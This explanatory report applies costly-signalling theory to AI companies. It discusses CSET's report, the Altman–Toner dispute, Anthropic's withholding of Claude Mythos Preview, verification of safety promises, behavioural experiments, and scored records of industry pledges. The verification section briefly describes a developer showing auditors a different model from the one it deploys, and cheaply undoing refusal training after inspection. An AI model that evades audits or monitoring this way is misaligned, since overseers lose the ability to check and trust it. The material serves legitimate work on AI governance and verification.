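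Most real signals combine several mechanisms. Quek gives the example of a nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Combining mechanisms can change whether bluffing is possible, as well as how costly the signal is. Slantchev (2005) showed in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that bluffing does not occur in models that treat sinking costs and tying hands separately, but becomes possible when a single military move does both.

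### How *Decoding Intentions* applied the scheme to AI

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 CSET report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, applies the four mechanisms to AI. Its three case studies cover military AI, US government promotion of "democratic AI" that respects human rights, and private companies' releases of language models.

In CSET's classification, a public commitment to test AI models ties hands, and a large investment in testing facilities is a sunk cost. Continuing verification of AI systems is an installment cost, as are tools for accounting for chips in data centres. Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect, is a reducible cost. The researchers' summary does not explain how a company recovers that investment, but one plausible way is through cheaper safety checks later. Only a firm that intended to carry out those checks would expect to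 get some of its money back this way.

Some of CSET's classification is questionable. It defines a costly signal as one for which the sender loses something by backing down. This describes tying hands but fits sunk and installment costs badly, since the sender bears those whether or not it backs down. CSET also lists licensing and registration requirements among the sunk costs, but a company that complies because the law requires it reveals very little about its priorities, though imposing the rules may reveal something about the government's.

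The case study of private companies compared OpenAI with Anthropic. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a system card, which described the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner judged that researchers received the card well, but that it was less successful as a signal of commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier overshadowed it. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and the model behind it was already in wide use. But competitors rushed to catch up, and Google created a "green lane" to speed products through internal review.

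Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classified the lost revenue as an installment cost. They wrote that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. The Decoder quoted this passage in *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

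The classification is reasonable, because Anthropic gave up more potential revenue with each month of delay. The size of the cost is harder to judge, because it depends on how much Anthropic expected to lose when it decided to wait. Before ChatGPT came out, even OpenAI did not foresee how popular a chatbot would be, so Anthropic may have believed it was giving up little. The later part of the delay, from ChatGPT's success at the end of November 2022 until Claude's release in March 2023, is better evidence because the demand was obvious by then. Even that part would be weak evidence if Claude was not ready to sell. Some observers also took the delay to mean that Anthropic would never release a model ahead of its competitors', but delaying one release does not by itself commit a company to holding back later ones.

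The comparison caused a dispute at OpenAI, because Helen Toner sat on its board and was also CSET's director of strategy. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman met Toner a few weeks before the board dismissed him and complained that the report seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's approach. He wrote in an email to colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner and that the report was dangerous to the company, particularly while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the data OpenAI had used. Toner defended the report as an academic analysis of how the public can understand the intentions of countries and companies developing AI.

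Altman then tried to have Toner removed from the board. According to a New Yorker article that The Decoder summarised, board members compared notes and found that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative. The board dismissed him, but he returned within five days and Toner left. In May 2024, in what Fortune (2024) described as her first extensive remarks on the affair, she accused him of repeated dishonesty. The disagreement over the report was therefore part of a wider loss of trust and does not by itself explain the dismissal.

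Altman's complaint makes sense in terms of signalling. He wrote in the email that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight", and outsiders would indeed expect a director to know things they did not. Praise for Anthropic from an OpenAI director is also a statement against interest, unlike the same praise from an Anthropic employee. Toner does not seem to have meant the report as a signal about OpenAI's internal affairs, but readers could still take it as one. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* includes the lesson that not all signals are intentional.

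### Claude Mythos Preview as cost and as advertisement

Anthropic withheld a model again on 7 April 2026. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but did not intend to release the model to the public because of its hacking abilities. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave selected technology partners access to the model so that defenders could find and fix weaknesses before less careful developers had comparable models.

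In Quek's scheme, the revenue that Anthropic gave up was an installment cost, which grew for as long as the restriction lasted. That period was fairly short. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 9 June 2026). Any fees from the Glasswing partners would have reduced the loss further.

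Critics can also read the restriction as an advertisement. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that they have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". By June, Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and had filed confidentially to go public. At that valuation, a rise of 1% is worth almost $10 billion to shareholders, so a small improvement in investors' opinion could offset a large loss of sales. This gain corresponds to the new investment of 2 in the worked example, but nobody outside the company can say whether the actual gain was larger or smaller than the cost.

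Critics who call the restriction advertising should compare it with an ordinary release, though they usually compare it with silence. Anthropic could also have shown off the model by selling it, and customers' results would probably have impressed investors more than a system card. So the restriction's advertising value is only the extra attention that came from withholding the model. Critics would need to show that this attention was worth more than nine weeks of general sales.

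Another benefit of restricting access is harder to dismiss. It protected Anthropic from the blame it would have faced if criminals had used the model to break into hospitals or banks, and an unconcerned firm would value that protection too. A firm without the computing capacity to serve many customers would also have lost little by turning them away.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's model Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. So Anthropic did not invent the danger, although Mythos may have been less of an advance in finding flaws than the publicity suggested.

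OpenAI had made a similar decision in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous and then released it in stages over the rest of the year. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a commentary on the two cases, points out that Amodei led the team that built GPT-2 and that Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, argued publicly for withholding it. OpenAI had no commercial product in early 2019, so the decision cost it hardly any revenue. Anthropic had paying customers in 2026, which makes the Mythos restriction the stronger signal. It is reasonable to treat the restriction as moderate evidence that Anthropic took the hacking risk seriously, but it is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a long delay, or one that let a competitor overtake it.

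### Costs that outsiders can check

In Spence's model, the employer can see how much education an applicant has. Likewise, a cost can change listeners' beliefs only if they can see it. They need to know that the sender performed the act, roughly what it cost, and whether the sender got anything back.

Some costs are easier to check than others. An escrow holder can confirm that a deposit exists. Anyone can read a published threshold, but somebody has to test the model to find out whether the company has crossed it. Forgone revenue is especially hard to check because the sales never happened. In a statement on American AI leadership, for instance, Amodei wrote that Anthropic gives up "significant short-term revenue" by refusing to serve companies controlled from the People's Republic of China. Outsiders can read the policy, but only Anthropic can estimate how much business it has turned away.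 Anthropic may also recover part of the cost through goodwill from politicians in Washington who favour such restrictions. The Claude delay had a similar weakness as a signal, because the public relied on Anthropic's own account of its reasons.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term fakeability for how hard it is to send a signal successfully without performing the act behind it. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example from a much simpler technology. Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly when their software detected an official test and polluted more on the road. An AI company could similarly show auditors a different model from the one it uses.

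Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote the essay before the US election of November 2024. By benignness he means that an AI system or its developer is not a significant danger to third parties. He argues that companies cut more corners when they cannot tell whether their competitors are taking precautions, so better evidence would help the companies as well as the public. The main obstacle is that the evidence may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. He suggests several ways around it:

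- Neutral auditors could examine confidential evidence and confirm a company's claim without publishing what they saw.
- Governments could require every company to disclose the same information, so that none puts itself at a disadvantage by disclosing alone.
- Rivals could share information in stages, with each side revealing more as the other does.
- Authorities could track the large amounts of computing power that advanced AI needs, which would make secret projects harder to hide.
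- A global reward scheme, similar to the bounties that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays, could compensate people who expose false claims.

Information that a company is compelled to disclose may show whether its voluntary statements were true, though the disclosure itself doesn't signal the company's intentions. Whistleblower rewards work more like tying hands, since they raise the chance that a company will face consequences for a false claim. Brundage warns that a badly designed reward scheme could encourage people to create the misconduct they report, or to leak dangerous technology.

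Patell and Guest explain why even a good inspection may leave doubts. To verify American restraint, an adversary would have to establish that the AI systems it knew about could not or would not help to attack it, and that no other powerful systems existed. Proving the latter might require intrusive tracking of computing hardware across the country. Developers can also cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, so inspectors would need to know that nobody had altered the model since they examined it. An auditor checking an AI company's promise not to train or use a certain kind of model would face the same problems on a smaller scale.

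Brundage suggests starting with pilot projects modeled on the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. He suggests trying similar arrangements on AI companies before militaries. In 2024 he wrote that his standard was far higher than any pre-release testing had yet achieved.

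## What laboratory and survey experiments show

Models of cheap talk and costly signals assume that people judge a message by what the speaker stands to gain from it. Economists and political scientists have tested this by giving volunteers private information and observing what they tell each other and whom they believe. Most of the volunteers were students or online survey-takers, so the results are better evidence of how people in general send and read signals than of how AI companies do.

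### Costless messages

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested a version of Crawford and Sobel's model, mainly on undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. (The journal version is *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2006).) A computer showed the sender a secret number, equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The sender reported a number to the listener, truthfully or not, and the listener chose an action from 1 to 9. As in the model, the listener earned most by matching the secret number, and the sender earned most if the action exceeded the secret number by a known bias. No two people played each other more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

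The table compares the results with the most informative outcome the model allows. A correlation of 1 means two things always move together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Bias | Truth and message: predicted | Actual | Message and action: predicted | Actual | Listener's average points: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 110 | 102 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 95 | 94 |
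| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 87 | 84 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 | 72 | 66 |

As predicted, messages became less informative as the bias grew. But except at the smallest bias, senders revealed more of the truth than predicted, and listeners relied more on their messages. At a bias of 4, half the length of the scale, messages were predicted to be worthless, but they still contained some information. One group played 31 rounds at this bias without clearly moving towards the prediction.

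Listeners with the most biased senders lost points by trusting them. They averaged 66 points, but would have averaged about 72 if they had ignored every message and always chosen 5. The messages did contain useful information. When a sender reported a 5, 44% of the true numbers were 1 and only 11% were above 5. After that message, choosing 5 would have earned about 70 points on average and choosing 3 about 80, so listeners would have done better to discount the message than to believe or ignore it.

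Cai and Wang attributed the results to differences in sophistication. Some senders always told the truth, while others reported the number they wanted the listener to choose. Some listeners believed whatever they heard, and others subtracted the bias first. About three-quarters of participants consistently fitted one of the types in this scheme. Senders benefit from exaggerating when some listeners are naive, and listeners can benefit from using the messages when some senders are honest.

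*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* summarises 25 years of experiments in which senders conveyed less information as their interests diverged from the listeners', but still revealed more than the cheap talk model predicts. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among Taiwanese participants. A listener who knows the sender's bias can correct a number by subtracting from it, but has no comparable way to correct a phrase in an open letter such as "global priority".

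### Promises

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) studied promises with a game between two students, here called the investor and the worker. The investor decides whether to start a joint project. If the investor declines, each gets $5. If the project goes ahead, a worker who shirks gets $14 and leaves the investor with nothing. A worker who makes an effort gets $10, and the investor has a five-in-six chance of $12. Because the project can fail even when the worker makes an effort, an investor who gets nothing can't tell whether the worker shirked.

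In some sessions the worker could first send the investor a note in their own words. The note wasn't binding, so a selfish worker would shirk regardless. But the share of workers who made the effort rose from 44% without notes to 67% with them, and the share of investors who started the project rose from 56% to 74%. When Charness and Dufwenberg raised the payoff for not starting the project to $7 each, notes raised the share of workers who made the effort from 25% to 49%. Letting the investor write the note instead made no significant difference.

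Across both versions, 38 of the 48 workers who promised to make the effort did so, compared with 14 of the 43 who made no promise. Of the workers who made the effort, 73% had promised to, as had 26% of those who shirked. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.9, which makes these costless promises moderately informative. This figure is rough, since the ratio was 1.5 in the $5 version and 5.2 in the $7 version. The ratio also doesn't show how much promising changed behaviour, because workers who already meant to make the effort may have been more likely to promise it.

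Charness and Dufwenberg attributed the effect of promises to guilt aversion, a dislike of letting people down. An investor who was certain of the worker's effort would expect $10 on average. If the worker thinks that the investor puts the probability of effort at τ, shirking disappoints the investor by 10τ. Shirking also gains the worker $4, so a worker whose sensitivity to guilt is γ makes the effort if

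10 × γ × τ > 4

With γ = 0.5, the worker shirks if τ is 0.7 and makes the effort if τ is 0.9. A promise works by raising τ.

To test for guilt aversion, the experimenters paid workers for accurate guesses about what investors expected. In the $5 version with notes, workers who made the effort put investors' expectation of effort at 73% on average, compared with 45% among those who shirked. This fits guilt aversion, but workers who had already decided to make the effort may have assumed that investors expected it.

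Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, ran an experiment to separate the two explanations and found that changes in expectations could not account for the effect of promises. He concluded that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, found evidence mainly for guilt aversion, with some support for a dislike of lying. People probably keep promises for both reasons.

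Another possibility was that workers kept their promises to impress the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure meant to remove the influence of outside observers. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

The effect of a promise depended heavily on its wording. When participants in *Broken Promises* could send only a bare, ready-made promise or nothing, they behaved much as they did when no messages were possible. Signing a text someone else drafted is more like sending the ready-made promise than writing a note by hand. This is some reason to give more weight to a company's own account of what it will do than to its name on a common pledge, although a trust game between students is weak evidence for a rule about companies.

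### Paying to be believed

A costly signal works only if concerned senders use it and listeners infer from it that they are concerned. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested both steps in three experiments on threats. Quek randomly gave some senders high resolve, meaning more reason to carry out the threat. These senders were more likely to pay a sunk cost, as the theory predicts. But receivers were just as likely to back down without the payment as with it. Threats made without it deterred 51% of receivers in an online version and 56% in a laboratory version at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The payment was small, at 2 on a scale of 0 to 10, but large enough in theory to separate resolved senders from bluffers.

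Quek later compared all four cost mechanisms in a survey of 1,707 American adults. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war over territory, and that the threat involved one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Type of cost | Costless | Low cost | High cost | Gain from costless to high |
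|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.85 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.46 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | 1.84 |

For three of the four types, a low cost made the signal no more credible than no cost did. This may explain why receivers in the 2016 experiments ignored a payment of the same size. Participants knew that X could have paid up to 10, so paying 2 may have looked half-hearted. An AI company that makes a token sacrifice could get the same reaction. The gain from a high installment cost was not statistically significant (p = 0.147), so the evidence that installment costs improve credibility is weak.

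Reducible costs produced the largest gain, partly because their costless version had the lowest score. At high cost, they scored almost the same as tying hands, so their advantage is less clear than the gain suggests. The four costless threats differed only in wording, yet their scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, which means the wording must have affected the ratings.

Officials may respond much as the public does. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and found that both sunk costs and tying hands affected how resolved the members thought a country was. The members differed considerably in how credible they found the signals, and these differences were more closely related to their foreign policy dispositions than to their military or political experience. Officials might similarly disagree about an AI company's sacrifice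 depending on what they already think of the industry.

Making a message harder to send can also make people trust it more without making the sender more trustworthy. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) reports an experiment in which recipients trusted promises more often when sending them took more effort, but the senders were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, recipients did not believe these senders were more trustworthy either. The ratings in Quek's surveys also measured only how believable the threats seemed, because Country X was imaginary and never had to act.

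### Survey experiments on AI warnings

Few experiments have tested how people respond to warnings about AI. The existing studies focus on the content of the warning, and none appears to have varied whether it came from an AI developer or someone else.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest study. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which they worried about more throughout. This weakens the criticism that warnings of extinction distract the public from present problems. But a reader can become more worried about AI without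 deciding whether the person who issued the warning was sincere.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents to see which had the most potential to mobilise people. Risks to jobs and children did best, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The extinction warning would therefore be a poor choice for companies that mainly wanted to alarm the public, although they might be aiming it at investors or governments instead.

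*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a March 2026 talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while among self-described experts, nobody raised theirs and 20% lowered them. The study had no control group and the attendees chose to come, so it is weak evidence about how the wider public would react.

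Polls give some indication of whom people believe about AI safety. In a survey of US adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, one in five trusted nobody for guidance on the subject. Others trusted sources including researchers at universities and non-profits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. Adults who knew less about current AI were more likely to rely on AI companies.

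A simple, direct test would be to show everyone the same warning, attribute it at random to a chief executive, an employee or a university scientist, and tell some participants that the speaker had lost something by issuing it. Researchers would then need to ask participants what they thought the speaker believed, as well as how dangerous they thought AI was.

### What carries over to AI companies

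Experiments have found for decades that messages become less informative as the interests of sender and receiver diverge. This is the finding most likely to apply to companies, and it does not depend on senders being unusually honest. Senders in the laboratory are often more honest than self-interest would explain, but this is a less reliable guide to how companies behave because the experiments differ from corporate communication in several ways.

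The stakes in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment were small. Participants earned about $16 on average, and a worker gained $4 by breaking a promise. Whether people would still keep their word with millions of dollars at stake depends partly on why they keep it. In the guilt model, guilt grows in proportion to the other person's loss, so multiplying every payoff by a million would not change the worker's decision. If people instead feel a fixed discomfort about lying, a large enough gain will outweigh it.

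Guilt has a different weakness, because it depends on what the listener expects. Charness and Dufwenberg note that poker players feel no guilt about bluffing, since nobody expects the truth from them. If the public assumes that AI companies will break their promises, managers have less reason to feel guilty about breaking them.

Repeated play should make companies more truthful than the students in these games, because the people who could punish a lie deal with the company for years. The effect is strongest for claims that somebody will eventually check, such as whether a company ran a promised test, and much weaker for forecasts of catastrophe, which might take many years to prove wrong.

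Lawyers and press offices probably make a company's statements more evasive. *Deceptive Communication* reports an experiment in which senders preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when they could tell part of the truth, because they didn't want to deceive people or look deceptive. A professional communications team can write an accurate but incomplete statement more easily than a student with a few minutes and a sheet of paper. A company's omissions may therefore reveal more than whether each sentence in its statement is true. Messages that employees write themselves are closer to the notes in the promise experiments.

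In the promise experiments, the person who made the promise also decided whether to keep it. A chief executive may make a promise that depends on the board, the investors and later managers. The executive might feel guilty about breaking it, but the others, who didn't make the promise, might not.

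## Scored records of whether firms kept their pledges

Students in promise experiments have to keep a promise for only a few minutes, while companies have to keep theirs through years of deadlines, budgets and changes of management. Several research teams have compared what companies signed with what they did afterwards, and the longest records come from outside AI. A listener wants to know what kind of company signs if they treat a signature as a signal, and whether signing changes a company's behaviour if they treat it as a commitment.

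### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989, when the industry was losing the public's trust. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, following several well-publicised accidents. The worst, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The association required every member to adopt the programme, which had ten guiding principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes listed areas for companies to work on but set no targets. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount.

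Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements when King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

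King and Lenox could measure the results because federal law already required all but the smallest chemical plants to report their toxic releases, whether or not the owner belonged to the association. They used the reports of 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, for the years 1987 to 1996. A pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of isopropyl alcohol, so they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated, for each sector and year, how much a plant of a given size would emit:

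expected emissions = α + β₁ × size + β₂ × size²

A plant that emitted more than this was dirtier than comparable plants. A firm's score was the average difference across its plants.

Large firms, well-known firms and firms that focused on chemicals were more likely to take part. These firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But firms that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to take part, so membership was, if anything, evidence of worse performance. This is adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the members its organisers least want. King and Lenox suggest that dirtier firms had more to learn from the programme. These firms also had more need of the protection it offered against critics, regulators and lawsuits.

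Members also improved no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in some of King and Lenox's models, but that difference was no longer significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully reported a large reduction that the programme had done nothing to bring about.

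One weakness of the study is that members may have reported their releases more carefully than other firms and so looked dirtier. Firms also choose whether to join, so members and non-members may differ in ways unrelated to the programme that affect their later emissions. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this second problem by using factors that influence whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect its pollution. One was whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. With data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the difference equalled three to four years of progress. The estimate could be wrong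 if early membership of the association reflected something else about a firm that affected its later emissions.

Self-selection makes it harder to find out whether a programme works, but it is the main thing to know when interpreting a signature.

### Whether sanctions help

King and Lenox blamed the poor results on the lack of penalties. They contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, which the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members, and government regulation limited competition between them. It could also call on the industry's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice showed the commission its own assessment of an operator, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. A trade association has less power by itself, partly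 because antitrust law often restricts the penalties competitors can impose on one another.

Responsible Care made outside certification mandatory from 2005, which let researchers test whether a lack of outside checks had been the problem. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) used data on 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

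King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. The certification studies suggest that checks may achieve little without such pressure. This may be because an auditor can confirm that a company follows the required management practices even if those practices do not reduce its emissions.

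The White House and Seoul commitments resemble Responsible Care before 2005 in that they came with no penalty or mandatory outside audit and leave companies a lot of discretion. However, only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so outsiders can watch each of them more closely than they could watch 1,500 chemical firms.

### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019, the chief executives of 181 large American companies signed a statement from the Business Roundtable, a business group, declaring a commitment to all their "stakeholders", including employees and local communities as well as shareholders. The statement was more like an open letter than Responsible Care was, because it was short and had no codes or annual reports attached. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) cites earlier research which found that almost none of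 the chief executives had asked their boards for approval.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal compared 141 publicly traded signatories with 3,961 other firms. The signatories were much larger than the typical listed company, so the researchers gave more weight to the other firms that resembled signatories, until the two groups matched in size, profitability, growth and several other respects. They then looked at federal penalties in 2018 and 2020, the years before and after the statement.

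| Type of violation | How much likelier signatories were to have one in a given year |
|---|---|
| Any | 21.2 percentage points |
| Labour | 14.3 percentage points |
| Environmental | 10.8 percentage points |

Firms in the weighted sample had at least one violation in 54% of the years studied. Given the 21-point gap, this implies a rate of roughly 65% for signatories and 44% for their peers. Signatories' carbon emissions were no lower than their peers', and by some measures higher. None of these differences narrowed after the companies signed. The pandemic disrupted business in 2020, but the violation results were similar when the researchers added data from 2017 and 2021.

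Many of these violations led to small fines. The most common were workplace safety violations, for which the median penalty was under $10,000. Raghunandan and Rajgopal point out that the law caps such fines, so they probably greatly understate the harm to workers.

Another 59 companies signed later, after seeing how the public reacted. Their records were no better or worse than those of non-signatories, although the group was too small to support a firm conclusion. The original signatories had taken more of a risk, and their records were worse, so signing early does not by itself show that a company is sincere.

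*CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) came to a much more favourable conclusion about the same statement. It argued that signing is a costly signal because a company that later acts against the statement risks public shaming, and an insincere company is more likely to do so. Suppose a shamed company loses 10, and a sincere signatory has a 10% chance of acting against the statement while an insincere one has a 50% chance. If outsiders notice every breach, the sincere company expects to lose 1 by signing and the insincere one expects to lose 5. If signing also brings each of them goodwill worth 2, only the sincere company signs. But if outsiders notice only one breach in five, the insincere company's expected loss falls to 1 and both companies sign.

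Dammann and Lawrence's evidence was that signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signatories also had higher ESG scores, which are commercial ratings of a company's environmental, social and governance performance, and their scores for the treatment of employees and communities later improved. Signatories' shares rose relative to other companies' on the day of the statement, but Dammann and Lawrence warned that this result might be a statistical artefact.

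The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Like Dammann and Lawrence, who used ESG scores from Refinitiv, Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that signatories had higher ESG scores, including Refinitiv's. Their earlier research had shown that such scores rise with how much information a company volunteers and are unrelated to its emissions or compliance record. Dammann and Lawrence replied to doubts about ESG ratings by saying that the statement is useful if it helps investors predict the ratings they care about. This is a fair answer for those investors, but the record of violations is a better guide for someone who wants to know whether a factory is safe.

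The withdrawals from Russia are better evidence for the statement, because leaving a market costs money and is hard to fake. But the difference was slight, and it concerned a single event that nobody had in mind when drafting the statement.

### How researchers scored the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed record for AI companies. It scores all sixteen companies that made the commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The White House had set up no system for monitoring the companies afterward.

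The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each using words from the original text. For example, the commitment to research on societal risks became four indicators: empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Only Google and Inflection got the point for trust and safety teams, which required a company to identify such a team and provide evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

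Wang and colleagues read company blog posts, technical reports and policies published up to 31 December 2024, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so that each company controlled the evidence about itself. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

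The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), leaving an average of about seven disputed indicators per company. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Anthropic second with 80.0%, a difference of one indicator, so their order means very little. The gap between OpenAI and Apple, which scored 13.3%, means more because OpenAI had evidence for 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple had evidence for only 4.

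The average score was 53.3%. Both versions of the paper report this figure in their results, but the abstract of the full version gives 52%, and the abstract of Wang and colleagues' shorter conference version gives 54%. Both versions also list Adobe at 36.7%, although the averages they report are possible only if Adobe scored 50%.

### What the companies did and did not document

The average conceals large differences between promises:

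| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reporting what their models can do | 16 |
| Joining a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Reporting inappropriate uses of their models | 15 |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 |
| Sharing information on risks through a forum | 7 |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Testing for every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
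| Empowering trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Running a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Helping citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies scored highest on promises they already had reason to keep, such as describing a model's capabilities, which is part of selling it. All sixteen companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Sharing non-public information with the government demands more of a company, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that satisfied the researchers.

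The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy of a model. This commitment had three indicators, and the sixteen companies together earned 8 of a possible 48 points, an average of 17%. (The results sections of both versions give 22.9%, which is inconsistent with the scores reported there.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two indicators, and eleven companies scored zero.

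Some of the zeros have innocent explanations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several signatories largely do not develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect. Meta let the public download the weights of its main models. Other companies may have good security but not want to describe it to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues replied that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, so others could probably disclose something without weakening their security. The companies also promised to publish evidence of what they did only in the commitment on public reporting.

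How much we can learn from a score of zero depends on how likely companies with good practices are to publicise them. Suppose that 80 out of 100 companies restrict which employees can access their model weights, but only 16 of them say so publicly. The other 64 would score zero, along with the 20 that have no restriction, so a company with a zero would still have a 76% chance of having the restriction.

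Now suppose that 80 out of 100 companies pay outsiders for finding flaws in their AI systems, and that 95% of those advertise it, because a secret reward attracts no reports. Then 4 companies with a scheme would score zero, as would the 20 without one, so a company that scores zero would have a 17% chance of having a scheme. In the actual study, companies averaged 34.4% on this commitment and eight scored zero, which Wang and colleagues found surprising because these rewards need publicity to work. That result is arguably more worrying than the lower average for securing weights.

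Companies could also earn points for a commitment that didn't apply to them. The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so people can identify them. But eight of the sixteen companies made no models that produce audio or images, and Wang and colleagues gave them full marks. The four indicators for this commitment are worth 13.3 percentage points, as much as Apple's entire score. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was about 84%, still higher than for any other commitment.

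Vague promises were easy to satisfy. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers questioned whether such high-level commitments are meaningful.

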